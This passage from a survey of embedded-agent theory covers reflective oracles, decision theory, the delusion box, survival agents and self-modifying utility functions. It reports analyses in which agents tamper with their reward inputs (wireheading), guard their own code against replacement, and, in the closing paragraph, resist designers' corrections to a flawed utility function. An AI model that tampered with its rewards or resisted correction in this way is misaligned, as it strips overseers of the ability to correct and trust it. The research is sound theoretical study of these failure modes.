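*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the idea into a theory of agents whose hypotheses are "universes" that each generate both the agent's actions and its inputs. With a reflective oracle, $M$ includes the universes that contain these agents, as long as the rest of the universe can also run on a machine with the oracle. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth as its history grows. Its total prediction loss is at most the number of bits needed to describe its universe, so a short-lived agent benefits only if that description is short.

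The paper also proposes a second oracle, which answers questions only about the mixture's predictions and does not fill in missing probability. However, all agents that use it must share one prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions before it acts. Each agent can therefore plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and with a small error. The planning limit should matter little under equation (1) if $T$ is known, because no plan has to go beyond step $T$.

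Both oracles answer instantly. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, partly because an algorithm can approximate it, but they see its unlimited computation as a serious limitation and don't know how it would treat recursive self-improvement. A Gödel machine rewrites itself largely to save computation steps. An agent that consults an oracle has no such steps to save, so the theory explains how an agent can have beliefs about itself but not when it should use part of its lifetime to improve its program.

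### What an action reveals about the rest of the world

When a hypothesis covers both the agent and its surroundings, an action can be evidence about the surroundings. Suppose an agent plays one round of a game against a program that may be a copy of it. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the other program will make the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. The expected payoff is $3p$ for cooperating and $p + 5(1-p)$ for defecting, so the agent cooperates if $p$ is above 5/7.

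This way of choosing follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory instead holds the other program's choice fixed. Defecting then earns 5 instead of 3 if the other program cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if that program defects, so the agent always defects.

Schmidhuber's target theorem seems closer to the causal rule, because both sides of its comparison use the same $Env$. A copy of the machine elsewhere in the world is part of $Env$, so the copy's present state is the same on both sides. A machine deciding whether to become a program that defects would therefore not treat its own decision as evidence about the copy's decision.

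### The delusion box

An agent inside the world may also be able to reach the device that sends it rewards. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this possibility with an imaginary mechanism they call the delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment, and every input to the agent passes through it. At first it passes inputs on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it, for example to replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

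Let $P$ be the agent's probability that its world contains such a box, and let $\bar r$ be the reward per step it expects in such a world if it doesn't use the box. Ring and Orseau compare

$$\text{value of using it} > P \cdot 1, \qquad \text{value of not using it} < P\,\bar r + (1-P)\cdot 1.$$

The agent is sure to use the box once the first bound is at least as high as the second. Rearranging gives

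$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

The threshold rises from about 0.67 for $\bar r = 0.5$ to about 0.91 for $\bar r = 0.9$, because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain.

The agent may use the box well before that, because both bounds are biased toward leaving it alone. The first includes no reward for the case where there is no box, and the second includes the maximum reward for that case. Suppose instead that the agent earns 0.5 with or without a box if it behaves normally, and earns 0 if it tries to reprogram a box that doesn't exist. It should then try as soon as $P$ is above ½. The argument also assumes that the agent has explored enough for $P$ to become as high as necessary.

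Ring and Orseau remark that a Gödel machine wouldn't avoid the box either, since equation (1) includes any reward the machine receives. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 0.5 per step, and gaining control of its input would take 100 steps without reward but then yield 1 per step. With 1,000 steps left, the takeover is worth 900 and normal work 500. A proof of this would be a correct proof of the target theorem. With fewer than 200 steps left, normal work is worth more, so the machine should continue it.

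Whether an agent uses the box to write its own inputs depends on its utility function. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is defined by its observations would also use the box, as would an agent that gets utility for predicting its inputs correctly, since it could make them trivial to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge wouldn't keep using it, because it would learn nothing new about the outside world from inputs it wrote itself.

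### When the environment can change the agent's code

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program. The agent now dies when a different program replaces it, even if the machine keeps running. They introduce a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

Such an agent can stop exploring. Suppose that action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent considers this pattern likely enough, it never takes action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, or becomes the only way to escape some danger, the agent won't find out. AIXI in the cliff example may be in the same position, but here even a temporary loss of code deters the agent.

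Their best-known claim, Statement 6, is that an optimal reward-maximizing agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an optimal survival agent. This holds for a special case in which the environment can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to give a reward of 0. In this case, the agent knows the true environment and can set its reward to 1 while still receiving the true information from outside, and both agents count rewards over the same number of future steps.

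Under these conditions, the reward maximizer gets 1 at every step while its code is intact and 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. Its total reward is therefore the number of steps its code survives. In effect, the box rewards it in the same way as Schmidhuber's gasoline robot, whose utility was proportional to its expected lifetime.

The two agents may behave differently under other conditions. If the simpleton also set the reward to 1, losing its code would not reduce the reward maximizer's reward, so it would have no reason to protect itself. Or suppose that using the box blinds the agent to danger, so that it survives for 10 steps with a reward of 1 each, whereas if it keeps watching the world it survives for 50 steps with a reward of 0.1 each. The reward maximizer uses the box, because its total reward is then 10 rather than 5, but the survival agent keeps watching.

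Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, though they give proofs where they can. They also expect agents that must learn about their environment to end up behaving like the optimal agents. This is doubtful for an agent that can die, since it may lose its code while learning or stop exploring too early to learn what the optimal agent knows.

### An agent computed by its environment

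In the model above, the environment stores the agent's code, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. Orseau and Ring removed the outside computer in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their model, the environment runs the agent's code itself, so the agent can't use more time or memory than the environment provides.

Let $c_t$ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step $t$. In slightly changed notation, their value function is

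$$V(c_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{c_t} \rho(c_t \mid c_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(c_{1:t}) + V(c_{1:t})\big],$$

where ρ (rho) gives the designers' beliefs about how the world develops, $u$ is the utility of what has happened so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The best agent is the initial program $c_1$ with the highest value, among all programs up to a chosen length.

The formula doesn't separate actions from inputs. Both are changes in the world, and the agent's state needn't stay within its original boundaries. The formula also has no last step $T$. The utility function has to specify which later patterns still have value, so the designers have to decide what counts as the agent's survival.

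Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent starts as a small block of cells that includes a pattern they call its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart exists and 0 afterwards. Other moving patterns can collide with the heart and destroy it.

Suppose we count the first 100 steps equally, and one such pattern will arrive at step 5 or step 20 with equal probability. Program A moves immediately and has a 60% chance of choosing a safe direction. Program B always finds a safe direction, but its calculation takes ten steps. If the heart isn't safe by the time the pattern arrives, it survives for only 4 or 19 steps. The values are then

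$$V(A) = 0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 11.5 = 64.6, \qquad V(B) = 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 100 = 52.$$

Program A is better, although B reasons more accurately. If the chance of an early arrival falls to 20%, A is worth 66.4 and B is worth 80.8. Thinking time needs no separate penalty, because the environment keeps changing while the agent calculates.

This definition also avoids the difficulties of self-reference for the designer, who calculates the value of each possible program and chooses the best, whether or not it contains a model of itself. But an agent evaluating its own next rewrite still has to reason about itself, within the time and memory available in its environment.

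When the environment contains the agent's code, rewards can depend on which program the agent runs. For any reward-maximizing program, there is an environment that always gives it 0 and gives every other program 1, so no such program can do as well as all the others in every environment. The choice of program therefore depends heavily on ρ, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we know too little about what ρ should be for our own universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a framework with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

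Orseau and Ring also argue that a Gödel machine can't predict, even in principle, that people might update its code, unless they propose the update through a special protocol. That may be too strong as a criticism of equation (1). In Schmidhuber's notation, the machine's next state depends on both $s$ and $Env$, so its axioms could describe an environment that overwrites the program. Such axioms would make proofs harder, because the machine could no longer assume that its successor will keep the code it starts with.

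### Which utility function judges the future?

The agent may also change its own goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that choose, with every action, the utility function or policy they will have at the next step. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that changes its utility function to a constant 1.

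Everitt and colleagues define three ways to evaluate such a change. Let $u$ be the present utility function and $u'$ the new one. Let π be the policy the agent now plans to follow, π′ the policy that its changed version will follow, and $h'$ the history after the next input. For a single change, the three values are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & E\big[u'(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}_{u'}(h')\big],\\
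\text{ignorant:}\quad & E\big[u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}_{u}(h')\big],\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & E\big[u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi'}_{u}(h')\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The subscript on $V$ shows which utility function evaluates the later steps. The hedonistic agent judges the future as its later self will judge it. The ignorant agent uses its present goals but overlooks the change in its behaviour. The realistic agent also uses its present goals, but it predicts what its changed version will do.

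Suppose the chess agent has ten steps left and we don't discount. Good play earns 0.6 per step under $u$ and careless play earns 0.1. The agent can make a good move now and change its utility function at the same time. The new function would then give its later self 1 whatever it did, so suppose it plays carelessly for the other nine steps.

| Agent | Value of keeping $u$ | Value of changing to $u'$ | What it does |
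|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

An endless game with a discount factor of 0.9 gives the same figures. Any agent that makes the change gets 1.5, measured by its original goal. The ignorant agent may make the change by accident. If the command also happened to improve the present move from 0.6 to 0.61, the ignorant agent would certainly accept it and lose about 4.5.

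Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. Setting utility to a constant 1 is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications that leave its present action in the world unchanged. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. They assume that the agent knows the consequences of each modification, and that utility and the environment's responses don't depend directly on the modification.

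A Gödel machine evaluates rewrites realistically. For example, it rejects a rewrite that would give it a utility function that rewards doing nothing. But the theorem about realistic agents doesn't apply to it directly, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent starts with an optimal policy and that choosing an action takes no time.

A realistic agent may still use something like a delusion box. Suppose the chess agent's utility is the reward it receives, as in equation (1), and it can alter the chess program to send a reward of 1 at every step. A realistic agent expects 10 from this and 6 from playing well, so it alters the program and leaves its utility function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues point out that a utility function can depend on the agent's actions as well as its inputs. A designer could therefore give no utility for rewards that follow tampering, but would have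 to specify which actions count as tampering.

A realistic agent also resists changes that its designers want. If they discover a mistake in $u$ and try to correct it, the agent judges the correction by the mistaken function and would reject it for the same reason it rejected the constant 1. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, it has a reason to stop that learning and keep its current function. It may even remove a rule that makes it explore, because exploring at random usually lowers expected utility under its current beliefs, which may be wrong.
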